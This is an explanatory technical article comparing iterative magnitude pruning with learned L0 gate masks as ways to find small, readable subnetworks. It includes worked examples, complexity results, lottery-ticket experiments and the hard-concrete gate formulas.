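# Iterative magnitude pruning and learned L0 masks as ways to find a small, readable subnetwork

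## What it means to look for the smallest subnetwork

Neural network pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little to its output. Engineers prune networks to save memory and computing time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out, have another reason to prune. If a task needs only a small part of the network, a person may be able to read that part connection by connection. Both groups want to remove as much as they can without losing accuracy, and they have two main ways of choosing what to remove. Iterative magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero in rounds. Learned masks attach a trainable gate to every weight or neuron and penalise the number of gates that stay open.

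### Masks, density and the L0 count

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A weight is the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero is the same as no connection. Gradient descent sets the weights by computing how the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training data, would change with each weight, and then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This process almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a newly trained network has all its connections, useful or not.

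A mask assigns a zero or a one to each weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry leaves some weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The remaining weights form a subnetwork, and they can either be frozen or trained further. The density of a subnetwork is the fraction of weights that the mask keeps. Most papers instead report "sparsity", which usually means the fraction removed, so a sparsity of 95% is a density of 5%.

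The L0 count, which most of the literature calls the L0 norm, is the number of nonzero weights. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks Through $L_0$ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) write each weight as the product of a nonzero number and a gate that is either 0 or 1, so the L0 count is the sum of the gates. They also let all the weights of one neuron share a gate, which gives the mask one entry per neuron. The unit matters when comparing sizes, because a subnetwork of seven neurons with a thousand incoming weights each is much larger than one of seven weights.

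### Two forms of the problem

"The smallest subnetwork that still works" leaves open what is fixed and what varies. One can fix the count and look for the least loss:

minimise loss(m) over all masks m with at most k ones.

*Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) poses the problem this way for neurons: given a trained network of N neurons, choose the n whose subnetwork has the lowest loss. Alternatively, one can fix the performance and look for the least count:

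minimise the number of ones in m over all masks m whose accuracy is at least a.

An engineer who has to fit a network into a phone's memory knows the value of k in advance, but someone who wants to read the network usually has only a behaviour to explain. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set a target loss of 0.15 on each of 20 simple Python-completion tasks and looked for the smallest part of the model that reached it.

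The two purposes also benefit from different levels of pruning. For compression, going from 90% to 95% of the weights removed matters a lot, because it roughly halves what the device must store. In a network with a million weights, that step reduces 100,000 connections to 50,000, which is still far too many to read. The reader benefits much later, say between 60 connections and 20. In the same network, this lowers the density from 0.006% to 0.002%, which saves a negligible amount of storage but may decide whether the diagram fits on a page and whether anyone can follow it. One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues drew in full, for closing a string with the right quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Interpreting each circuit took them roughly a researcher-day, part of which they spent removing by hand the superfluous nodes that their pruning algorithm had left. They also caution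 that size is "only a proxy for interpretability", although *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in such models have explanations of their own.

Fixing the performance requires a rule for what counts as "still works". Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, use one that is easy to state. Their subnetwork must preserve 98% of the full network's accuracy above chance:

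threshold = chance + 0.98 × (full accuracy − chance),

where chance is 1/K for a task with K classes. For a network that labels images from ten classes with 88% accuracy, the threshold is 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.78, or about 86.4%. The subtraction of chance matters most for weak networks. Suppose a network scores 51% on a two-class task. A rule that demanded 98% of its raw accuracy would accept 49.98%, which a coin toss beats, and the smallest passing subnetwork would be an empty one. The above-chance rule demands 50.98%.

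The 98% threshold is a convention. Butkus and colleagues chose it to keep essentially all of the accuracy while allowing for measurement noise, and they repeated the analysis at 99% and 95%. Changing the threshold changed the average number of channels kept per active layer by at most 0.64, whereas their training penalties reduced it from 33 to 7 (a channel is the convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron). The choice of threshold therefore made little difference for their networks, most of which were trained with penalties that push unneeded channels towards zero. A network without such a clear division between used and unused parts could well be more sensitive to it.

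There is also a way to avoid fixing either quantity, which is to add them together. Louizos and colleagues minimise

loss + λ × (L0 count),

where λ is the price of one nonzero weight. A weight is worth keeping if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ. Two standard scores for choosing between statistical models, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, correspond to particular values of λ. In pruning, by contrast, λ is usually a dial: a higher value gives a smaller subnetwork, and one turns it until the count or the accuracy is acceptable.

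### An example with two weights

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how these pieces fit together. Let the "network" be

y = 0.2·x1 + 1.0·x2,

where x1 and x2 are independent inputs with mean zero and standard deviations 10 and 0.5. Dropping a weight w whose input has standard deviation s produces an average squared error of w²s². For the first weight this is 0.04 × 100 = 4, and for the second it is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Because the inputs are independent, the error from dropping both is the sum, 4.25. For the same reason, retraining the survivor would not help, since its best value is the one it already has. Two weights allow four masks:

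| Weights kept | L0 count | Density | Squared error | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Second only | 1 | 50% | 4 | 5 | 4.1 |
| First only | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | **1.25** | 0.35 |
| Both | 2 | 100% | 0 | 2 | **0.2** |

The best mask keeps both weights when λ is below 0.25 (such as λ = 0.1), only the first when λ is between 0.25 and 4 (such as λ = 1), and neither when λ is above 4. If the mask must keep exactly one weight, the best choice is again the first. If the mask must instead reach a set level of performance, the choice depends on the threshold. Keeping only the first weight eliminates about 94% of the empty network's error, which meets a 90% threshold but not a 98% one.

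The smaller of the two weights is the one worth keeping. A procedure that deleted the weight with the smallest absolute value would remove the 0.2 and cause an error of 4, sixteen times the error from removing the other weight. This happens because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input. If x1 were measured in units ten times as large, its standard deviation would be 1 and its weight 2.0, and the same procedure would correctly remove the other weight.

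The L0 count differs from a more familiar penalty, the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. In this example, an L1 penalty with strength 0.1 would keep both weights but shrink the second from 1.0 to 0.8, because the penalty grows with a weight's size. An L0 penalty adds λ for each nonzero weight, whatever its value, so it causes no such shrinkage, as Louizos and colleagues stress.

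The λ form can miss the best mask of a given size, a limitation the table does not show. Suppose the lowest achievable losses with zero, one and two weights were 4, 3 and 0, as might happen when two connections help little unless both are kept. The best one-weight mask would beat the empty mask only if λ were below 1, and would beat the full mask only if λ were above 3. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the λ form never selects this mask, even though it has the lowest loss of any one-weight mask.

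### Why the exact answer is out of reach

A mask either keeps or removes each weight, so a network with d weights has 2^d possible masks. Twenty weights give about a million masks, few enough for a computer to check them all. Three hundred weights give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fixing the number of weights to keep does not help much, because there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 weights out of 1,000.

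A large number of candidate subnetworks is a problem only if the weights can't be judged separately. In the example they can be, because the errors add, so sorting the weights by w²s² would be enough even with a million of them. In a real network, however, the effect of removing one connection depends on which others are present. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports, for instance, that some components act as backups and become active only once the primary component is gone, so a procedure that deletes connections one at a time may miss them.

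Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy circuit to show how far such interactions can mislead a search. It has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes, whose values it combines by exclusive-or (the result is 1 when an odd number of the values are 1). The nodes compute x2, x1, x1, x1⊕x2, x1⊕x2 and 0, where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, and the duplicates cancel, so the whole circuit outputs x2. The authors distinguish four senses in which a subnetwork that preserves this output may be "minimal":

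- Quasi-minimal: at least one node is indispensable. The first five nodes qualify, since removing the first breaks the output, although most of the others are superfluous.
- Locally minimal: removing any single node breaks the output. The first three nodes qualify, but removing the second and third together does no harm.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of nodes breaks the output. The second and fourth nodes qualify, because x1 ⊕ (x1⊕x2) = x2.
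- Cardinally minimal: no working subnetwork has fewer nodes. Only the first node on its own qualifies.

Only the last of these is the smallest subnetwork in the ordinary sense, and the faster procedures do not guarantee finding it. According to Hadad and colleagues, a binary search guarantees quasi-minimality, with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Going through the nodes repeatedly until no single one can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests grows with the square of the size. If adding parts to a working subnetwork never broke it, a single greedy pass would give a subset-minimal result. The toy circuit violates this condition, because its first node works alone but fails when the second is added.

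Butkus and colleagues describe their procedure as finding the smallest subnetwork that meets the 98% rule. The procedure ranks the channels by the magnitude of their weights and runs a binary search for a single cutoff. Their network has 6 layers of 48 channels, 288 in all, so the search can reach at most 289 of the 2^288 possible masks. The result is the smallest subnetwork along that ranking, which is sufficient for their purpose of comparing networks with one another, but it may be larger than the true minimum.

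Results from complexity theory suggest that no fast algorithm can replace trying every mask to find the minimum, at least in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. *Amenable Sparse Network Investigator* (2022) notes that least squares with a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients is already NP-hard. That problem is the two-weight example with more inputs and with correlations between them. For masks on a general loss function, *Effective Neural Network $L_0$ Regularization With BinMask* (2023) notes that even deciding whether some mask brings the loss below a given value is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

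Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove the corresponding result for standard multilayer networks. Finding a set of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-hard, and requiring the set to match the output on all possible inputs puts the problem in an even harder class. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard to approximate: under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gives a related result about choosing any network that approximates a given function. That problem involves no larger network to mask, so the result applies to pruning only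 by analogy.

These results all concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier than that. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

Another idea is to minimise the loss and the count together by gradient descent, which can handle millions of weights. But gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the count doesn't provide a useful one. In the example, lowering the second weight from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0625 and leaves the count at two. Lowering it to 0.001 raises the error to almost 0.25, and the count is still two. The count falls only when the weight is exactly zero, so its slope is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Adding λ times the count to the loss therefore changes none of the gradients, and gradient descent would return the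 weight to 1.0 even at λ = 1, where removing the weight would give a lower total.

Both families of methods therefore replace the exact problem with an easier one. Instead of searching over combinations of weights, magnitude pruning ranks the weights by absolute value within each round, which leaves a choice among d + 1 nested masks. Learned masks keep the penalty coefficient λ but let each mask entry take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that the penalty has a slope for gradient descent to follow.

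## The case for removing the smallest weights in rounds

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) uses the absolute value of a trained weight as an estimate of how much the network needs it. The procedure alternates between training and deletion:

1. Give the weights small random values and keep a copy of them. Start with a mask of all ones.
2. Train the network in the usual way, holding every masked weight at zero.
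3. Rank the remaining weights by absolute value.
4. Delete the smallest fraction p of them, usually 20%, by setting their mask entries to zero.
5. Either return the survivors to their values in the copy (rewinding) or leave them at their trained values.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches the desired size, or until its accuracy after retraining falls below the threshold. In the second case, go back to the last mask that passed.

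Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, recommend a version of this procedure as a default. The same settings worked on every network they tried, whereas the best rival methods needed network-specific settings or a search by reinforcement learning. Apart from the choices that any training run requires, the user sets only one number, p.

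IMP also lets the user choose the exact size of the subnetwork. To get 50 weights, the user keeps the top 50 in the ranking in the last round, whereas the L0 penalty coefficient λ controls size only indirectly. A single run produces a series of nested subnetworks, along with the retrained accuracy of each. IMP adds no trainable parameters, while a learned mask with one gate per weight doubles their number. The drawback of nesting is that a weight deleted in an early round never returns.

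### The arithmetic of rounds

After n rounds the density is (1 − p)^n. At p = 20%, 18 rounds leave 0.8^18, or 1.8% of the weights. Going from d weights down to k takes

n = ln(k/d) / ln(1 − p)

rounds, rounded up. For a network of 10,000 weights and a target of 50, this gives 23.7, so 24 rounds, which leave 47 weights. Smaller fractions take many more rounds:

| p | Rounds from 10,000 weights to 50 or fewer | Weights removed in one round at 50 |
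|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 25 |
| 20% | 24 | 10 |
| 10% | 51 | 5 |
| 2% | 263 | 1 |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to read the result. At 50 weights, a 20% round removes ten connections and leaves 40, and the next two rounds leave about 32 and 26. If the task needs 27 weights, the network passes at 32 and fails at 26, so the procedure returns a subnetwork with five unnecessary connections. A readable endpoint therefore requires smaller steps. The number of rounds stays manageable if these steps come only at the end. Pruning 20% per round for 24 rounds, then deleting one weight per round from 47 down to 20, takes 51 rounds.

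The same procedure works on whole neurons, but removing a given share of the neurons can remove a larger share of the weights. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights. Its example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output, for a total of 40 weights. Removing 20% of the weights leaves 32. Removing 20% of the hidden neurons, one from each layer, leaves 28, because each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are removed too.

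Lastruccio and colleagues also describe a clean-up step that is useful when the network is close to a readable size. Deleting individual weights can leave a neuron with no incoming connections, so that it outputs a constant. They multiply that constant by each outgoing weight, add the product to the bias (the fixed term in a neuron's sum) of the receiving neuron, and delete the constant neuron. This leaves the network's output unchanged and removes connections from the diagram that a ranking by size could have kept for many more rounds.

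### Frankle and Carbin's experiments

Pruning by size in rounds is older, but Frankle and Carbin (2018) introduced the version with rewinding in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They hypothesised that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same initial weights, equals the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call this a "winning ticket", meaning a matching subnetwork that starts from the original initialisation.

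Their main test used Lenet-300-100, a network with about 266,000 weights and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each round they trained for 50,000 steps, deleted the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer (10% in the small output layer), and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. They ran the whole experiment five times.

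Moderate pruning improved the network. With 21.1% of its weights left, after seven rounds, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, after nine rounds, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Both advantages shrank with further pruning, and with 3.6% left, after 15 rounds, the subnetwork only matched the full network's training speed and accuracy.

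To test the rewinding, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random initial weights. Accuracy then fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the original initial weights. To test the rounds, they did all the pruning in one step. These subnetworks beat the full network until only about 5% of the weights remained, but subnetworks pruned in rounds learned faster and were more accurate at small sizes.

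A density of 3.6% still leaves about 9,500 weights, roughly two hundred times as many as a page-sized diagram can hold. Starting from a smaller network did not help. When Frankle and Carbin varied the widths of the hidden layers, the pruned networks all returned to the accuracy of the original at between 9,000 and 15,000 weights. Accepting lower accuracy would allow smaller subnetworks, but these experiments are evidence about compression, and using IMP to reach fifty weights extrapolates from them.

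For their larger networks, Frankle and Carbin compared two ways of ranking weights. Per-layer ranking deletes the same fraction of every layer, while global ranking puts all the weights in one list. In VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 20 million weights, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million. At a density of 1.5%, per-layer pruning would leave 26 weights in the first and about 35,000 in the last. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that such small layers become bottlenecks. They found winning tickets down to a density of 1.5% with global ranking, but only down to 6.9% with per-layer ranking.

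These results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the usual rate for VGG-19, the rewound subnetworks did no better than ones with new random weights, and Frankle and Carbin had to raise the rate gradually from zero to find any winning tickets. For Resnet-18, they found no settings that worked at the usual rate. Later work addressed this problem by rewinding the weights to a different point.

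### What to do with the survivors

There are three ways to treat the surviving weights between rounds:

- **Rewind.** Return them to their values at or near the start of training, and repeat the training from there.
- **Fine-tune.** Keep their trained values and train further at a small, constant learning rate. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), a replication of the work of Renda and colleagues, used a rate of 0.001.
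- **Continue.** Keep their trained values but repeat the original schedule of learning rates, including the large early steps. Renda and colleagues introduced this as "learning rate rewinding", although the weights themselves do not go back.

In larger networks, the rewind point has to come after some initial training. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 for 15,970 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rewinding to step 0 or step 1,250 did not give matching subnetworks, but rewinding to step 5,000 did. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, step 2,000 of 62,400 was late enough. The signs of the initial weights may be all that needs to be kept from them. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) report that a pruned network with new initial weights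 trains well as long as the weights keep their original signs.

Renda and colleagues compared fine-tuning, rewinding and continued training on three image-recognition networks and one translation network, with three training runs for each setting. Rewinding gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning at the same network size, and continued training did as well as rewinding or slightly better. With continued training and rounds that each removed 20% of the remaining weights, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with about 17% of its weights left.

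Frankle and Carbin had earlier found the opposite, with rewinding in every round preserving accuracy at smaller sizes than continuing to train. The two studies measured different things. Frankle and Carbin returned the surviving weights to their initial values at the end under both treatments, so they measured how well each mask suited the initial weights. Renda and colleagues kept the trained values and measured the accuracy of the final network. Someone who only wants a small network that performs the task can therefore continue training, and needs to rewind only if the subnetwork must also be trainable from an early point. Even then, rewinding in every round may be unnecessary, because Paul and colleagues took masks found by continued training, rewound the weights once, and reached the same error.

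### Why several small cuts work better than one

Paul and colleagues attribute the need for rounds to the shape of the loss around the trained network. Deleting weights moves the network a distance R, where R² is the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. Retraining can then adjust only the remaining weights. On their account, it restores the accuracy only if the region of equally good networks around the original trained network contains one in which the deleted weights are zero.

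The size of that region differs by direction. The loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If h_i is the curvature in direction i and ε is the tolerable rise in loss, one can travel a distance r_i = √(2ε/h_i) before using up the tolerance. For a cut that removes weights at random, Paul and colleagues obtain an approximate limit on the fraction f that can go in one round:

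f < average over all directions of r_i² / (R² + r_i²).

A direction counts as nearly 1 if it stays flat for much longer than R, the length of the cut, and as nearly 0 if it is steep. Suppose r_i is 3 in 80% of directions and 1/3 in the rest. With a cut of length 1, these directions count as 0.9 and 0.1, so f can be at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. With a cut of length 2, the limit falls to 56%. Deleting a larger fraction f of the weights makes the cut longer, which lowers the limit on f.

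To test the formula, they tried cuts of 10% to 90% at successive stages of pruning. It predicted well which random cuts the network could recover from, though cuts of the smallest weights sometimes succeeded slightly beyond the predicted limit. The loss also became steeper as the network shrank, so the largest tolerable cut fell from stage to stage. A constant p is therefore too small in the early rounds and too large in the late ones, which is a second reason to take smaller steps near the end. None of their networks came close to a readable size, so how small the steps must become at that size is unknown.

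This explains why a large cut fails but not why a second small one succeeds. The first round removes the smallest fifth of the weights, so without retraining, the second would have to remove larger ones, which would change the network more. Paul and colleagues found that the network again had many weights close to zero after rewinding or continuing, but fewer after fine-tuning. They conclude that the main role of retraining is to produce new small weights to remove.

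The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks because those runs differed in two ways. They used a learning rate 100 times smaller than the original peak, and they switched off weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that pulls every weight towards zero. Removing this penalty could by itself explain some of the shortage of small weights.

### Whether size tracks importance

All of this assumes that small weights are the ones to remove. Near the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, and deleting a single weight w then raises the loss by about

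½ × h × w²,

where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. Paul and colleagues trace the idea of pruning by curvature to a method of 1989 called "optimal brain damage". Ranking by absolute value amounts to leaving out h, which is harmless if h is about equal for all weights, or larger for larger weights.

Removing the smallest weight fails in the two-weight example because the curvatures h are very unequal. Standardising the inputs (dividing each by its standard deviation) makes the curvatures equal, which fixes the problem in that example.

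The repair applies only to the first layer. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but moves the incoming weights up the ranking and the outgoing ones down. Weight decay limits this arbitrariness. Among these rescalings, the sum of squared weights is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so the penalty pulls each neuron towards that scale, though it does not make the curvatures equal.

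The experimental evidence for the assumption is favourable but limited. Paul and colleagues found that removing the smallest 20% of weights moves the network in a flatter direction than removing a random 20%, but they leave open why. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, reduced an image-recognition network to a density of 27.1%. Accuracy was 95.08% when they deleted the smallest weights and 92.35% when they deleted weights at random. Choosing weights by size clearly helped, but random deletion was less than three points worse at this density, so this was a mild test.

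Weight size becomes a useful guide to which weights to remove only through training. When Frankle and Carbin deleted the smallest weights before any training, the result was worse than a winning ticket with new random weights. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied small networks that evaluate logical formulas and whose internal patterns they could read directly. They argue that training gradually encodes these patterns in the sizes of the weights. Early in training, their measures based on the patterns themselves predicted the final patterns better than weight size did.

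One of their runs also shows that a weight's size is a poor measure of what it contributes to the trained network. Keeping only the largest 25% of the trained weights reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 72.5%, so the small weights mattered collectively. Returning the same 25% to their initial values gave 85.6% without retraining, and retraining raised this to 96.3%. The large weights formed a good subnetwork to retrain, even though they could not reproduce what the full network had learned. This is a single run on a toy problem, but Zhou and colleagues had already found masks that bring an untrained network to 86% accuracy on MNIST.

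### The cost of repeated training

The usual objection to IMP is that it takes too much compute. Each round is a complete training run, so the 24 rounds from 10,000 weights to 50 require 25 runs, counting the last retraining. Frankle and Carbin said they left out larger datasets because each trial required training a network 15 or more times in succession. A network of 10,000 weights takes little compute to train repeatedly. For large networks, there are two ways to reduce the compute needed.

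Varying the size of the cuts can reduce the number of rounds. Paul and colleagues chose each cut so that the network stayed within the region of good networks before retraining. In one example on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, they reached a density of about 9% in 7 rounds instead of 11, with a third less computation.

Qureshi and colleagues go further and delete weights during a single training run. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they rank the surviving weights across the whole network and delete enough of the smallest that density falls linearly from its starting value to the target. Deleted weights never return. Over five runs, their version of ResNet-18 averaged 95.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% density, against 95.27% for the full network. It scored 95.06% at 10% density and 93.86% at 5%. One training run is enough to remove 80 to 90% of this network's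 weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

Qureshi and colleagues also claim an advantage over IMP, with 95.12% accuracy against 90.5% at a density of 27.1%, but their evidence does not support it. They did not run IMP themselves and took the 90.5% from Frankle and Carbin's paper. Their network has about 11.2 million parameters, while Frankle and Carbin's network of the same name has about 271,000. Before pruning, the larger network scored 95.27% and the smaller one 90.5%, so the difference between the full networks accounts for the whole gap. On Lenet-300-100, where the architectures match, Qureshi and colleagues report 98.88% against about 98.5% at a density of 21.1%, but from one run and with a different training recipe.

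The straight-line schedule that Qureshi and colleagues used is also poorly suited to finding a readable subnetwork, because it deletes a large share of the remaining weights at the end. Going from 10,000 weights to 50 over 200 epochs means deleting about 50 weights after each epoch, so the last deletion would halve the network from 100 weights to 50. A cubic schedule, used in earlier work on gradual pruning, deletes most of the weights early and very few at the end. At a density of 27.1%, a polynomial schedule gave Qureshi and colleagues slightly higher accuracy than the straight line (95.31% against 95.08%), but they kept the straight line because it is simpler. A single run also doesn't produce a series of retrained subnetworks, as IMP does. Its intermediate masks are nested, but the network has only an epoch to adapt to each one, and Qureshi and colleagues trained separately for each of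 the seven densities they report.

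## The case for random gates trained with an L0 penalty

Magnitude pruning removes connections between training runs, based only on the trained weights, so it needs a proxy for importance. A learned mask is chosen during training, when gradient descent can weigh each connection's effect on the loss against a penalty for keeping it. The L0 count has no usable gradient, so Louizos and colleagues made the gates random. Their method is still used with its original settings, for example in *CLOSURE* (2026), which looks for anomalies in multichannel time series.

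### From a mask to a set of probabilities

Recall that each weight is a trainable nonzero value v times a gate z. Now let chance set the gate, so that z is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable). The expected number of open gates is the sum of the probabilities, and training minimises

average loss over random masks + λ × (π1 + π2 + … + πd).

Unlike the count, this sum changes smoothly, so the penalty has a slope of λ with respect to every π.

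In the two-weight example, closing the first gate causes an error of 4 and closing the second an error of 0.25. The objective is therefore

4(1 − π1) + 0.25(1 − π2) + λ(π1 + π2).

At λ = 1, raising π1 by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.3, while raising π2 by 0.1 increases it by 0.075. So gradient descent moves π1 to 1 and π2 to 0, which is the best mask for this λ.

Optimizing probabilities instead of masks does not change the best answer. If the values v are fixed, the average loss is linear in each π separately, so some minimum has every π at 0 or 1, and that minimum is the best mask. Finding it is still just as hard. When gates interact, gradient descent can settle on probabilities that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would be better.

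Louizos and colleagues also derive this objective from a Bayesian model in which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve. In that model, λ is the information needed to record the value of one surviving weight. The derivation drops a term that depends only on the gate probabilities. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) advises keeping this term if the probabilities are meant to express uncertainty. Without it, a π of 0.6 does not mean 60% confidence that the network needs the weight.

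### A gate that has a slope and can still be zero

The average loss is harder to handle than the penalty. It covers 2^d masks, so training has to estimate it from a few sampled ones, and a sampled gate of 0 or 1 almost never changes when π changes slightly. Botteghi and Fasel go through the earlier ways of getting a gradient anyway:

- REINFORCE multiplies the loss of each sampled mask by the slope of that mask's log-probability. This is right on average but very noisy, because every gate receives the same loss figure, whichever gate was responsible for it.
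- The straight-through estimator samples gates of 0 or 1 but ignores the jump between them when it computes the slopes, which biases the gradient.
- The concrete distribution (short for "continuous relaxation of discrete") replaces the gate with a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. These numbers have proper slopes, but they never equal zero, so no connection ever disappears.

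Louizos and colleagues start from the concrete distribution and add a stretch and a clip. At each training step, every gate goes through four operations:

1. Draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function.
3. Stretch the result: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, with γ below 0 and ζ above 1.
4. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

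The result is a hard-concrete gate with a trainable parameter, log α, and a temperature, β, that controls how strongly the samples cluster near the two ends. Louizos and colleagues set β = 2/3 and stretch the samples to the range from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1. Clipping then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

For a gate with log α = −1, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.027 and s̄ = −0.067, so the gate is 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.12, and a draw of 0.95 gives s̄ = 1.04, so the gate is 1. This gate is exactly 0 in 35.5% of draws, exactly 1 in 6.9%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest.

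All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on log α. Once u is known, the gate is an ordinary function of log α. Its slope is

(ζ − γ) × s(1 − s) / β

when the gate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and zero when the clip applies. For u = 0.5 and log α = −1 the slope is 0.27. Gradient descent can therefore train log α in the same way as a weight. Louizos and colleagues draw only one set of gates for each batch of training examples, which makes the gradients noisier but keeps each step cheap.

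The noise also lets a connection that closes too early come back, whereas IMP deletes connections for good. If a gate without noise reached zero, the clip would remove its gradient, and the loss could never reopen it. A random gate with log α = −3 is still open in 20% of samples, and in most of those both log α and the weight behind it receive a gradient from the loss. The disadvantage is that this gradient is intermittent. At log α = −1, the loss gives log α no gradient in 42% of samples, although Louizos and colleagues expect this to do little harm because ReLU networks train well with the same kind of gap.

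### The penalty and the test-time gate

The penalty needs the probability that a gate is open, and *CLOSURE* includes a short derivation. The gate is above 0 when s exceeds −γ/(ζ − γ), which is 1/12 at the usual settings. Undoing the sigmoid turns this condition into

log u − log(1 − u) > β·log(−γ/ζ) − log α.

The left side follows the logistic distribution, which means that it falls below any number x with probability σ(x). Hence

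P(open) = σ(log α − β·log(−γ/ζ)),

which is σ(log α + 1.6) at the usual settings. Training adds λ times the sum of these probabilities to the loss. Because the formula is exact, this half of the objective needs no sampling.

After training, the user needs one fixed network instead of a random one. Louizos and colleagues obtain it by leaving out both the noise and the temperature:

test-time gate = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

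The table compares this gate with its random counterpart. The last column gives the median of the random gate, which a later version of the method uses instead.

| log α | Open in training | Exactly 1 in training | Test-time gate (2017) | Median gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 60% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 64.5% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 40% | 3% | 0.04 | 0 |
| −2.4 | 31% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
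| −3 | 20% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

A gate with log α = −1 is open in 64.5% of training samples, but its test-time value is only 0.22. The 2017 rule closes a gate only when log α falls below about −2.4, where the gate is still open in 31% of samples. Training therefore does not optimise the network that the user tests. That network also differs from the average of the sampled networks, since the mean gate value at log α = −1 is about 0.29. The final mask can contain fractions, because any gate with log α between −2.4 and 2.4 ends up between 0 and 1.

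### What the penalty offers

The main attraction of an L0 penalty is that it penalises the number of nonzero weights directly, so it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. An L1 penalty can shrink the larger weights a lot before it removes any of the smaller ones. Suppose a linear network has two standardised inputs, so that their curvatures are equal, and true weights of 1.0 and 0.5. An L1 penalty of strength λ moves each weight towards zero by λ/2. Removing the smaller weight takes λ = 1, which also halves the larger one to 0.5. This shrinkage adds a squared error of 0.25, as much as the removal itself. An L0 penalty with λ between 0.25 and 1 removes the smaller weight and leaves the larger one at 1.0.

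This argument is weaker when L1 is used only to choose which weights to keep, because retraining those weights without the penalty undoes the shrinkage. It also assumes that the gates of the remaining weights end at 1. A gate that ends at 0.22 shrinks its weight by 78%, unless the weight's value before gating has grown to compensate.

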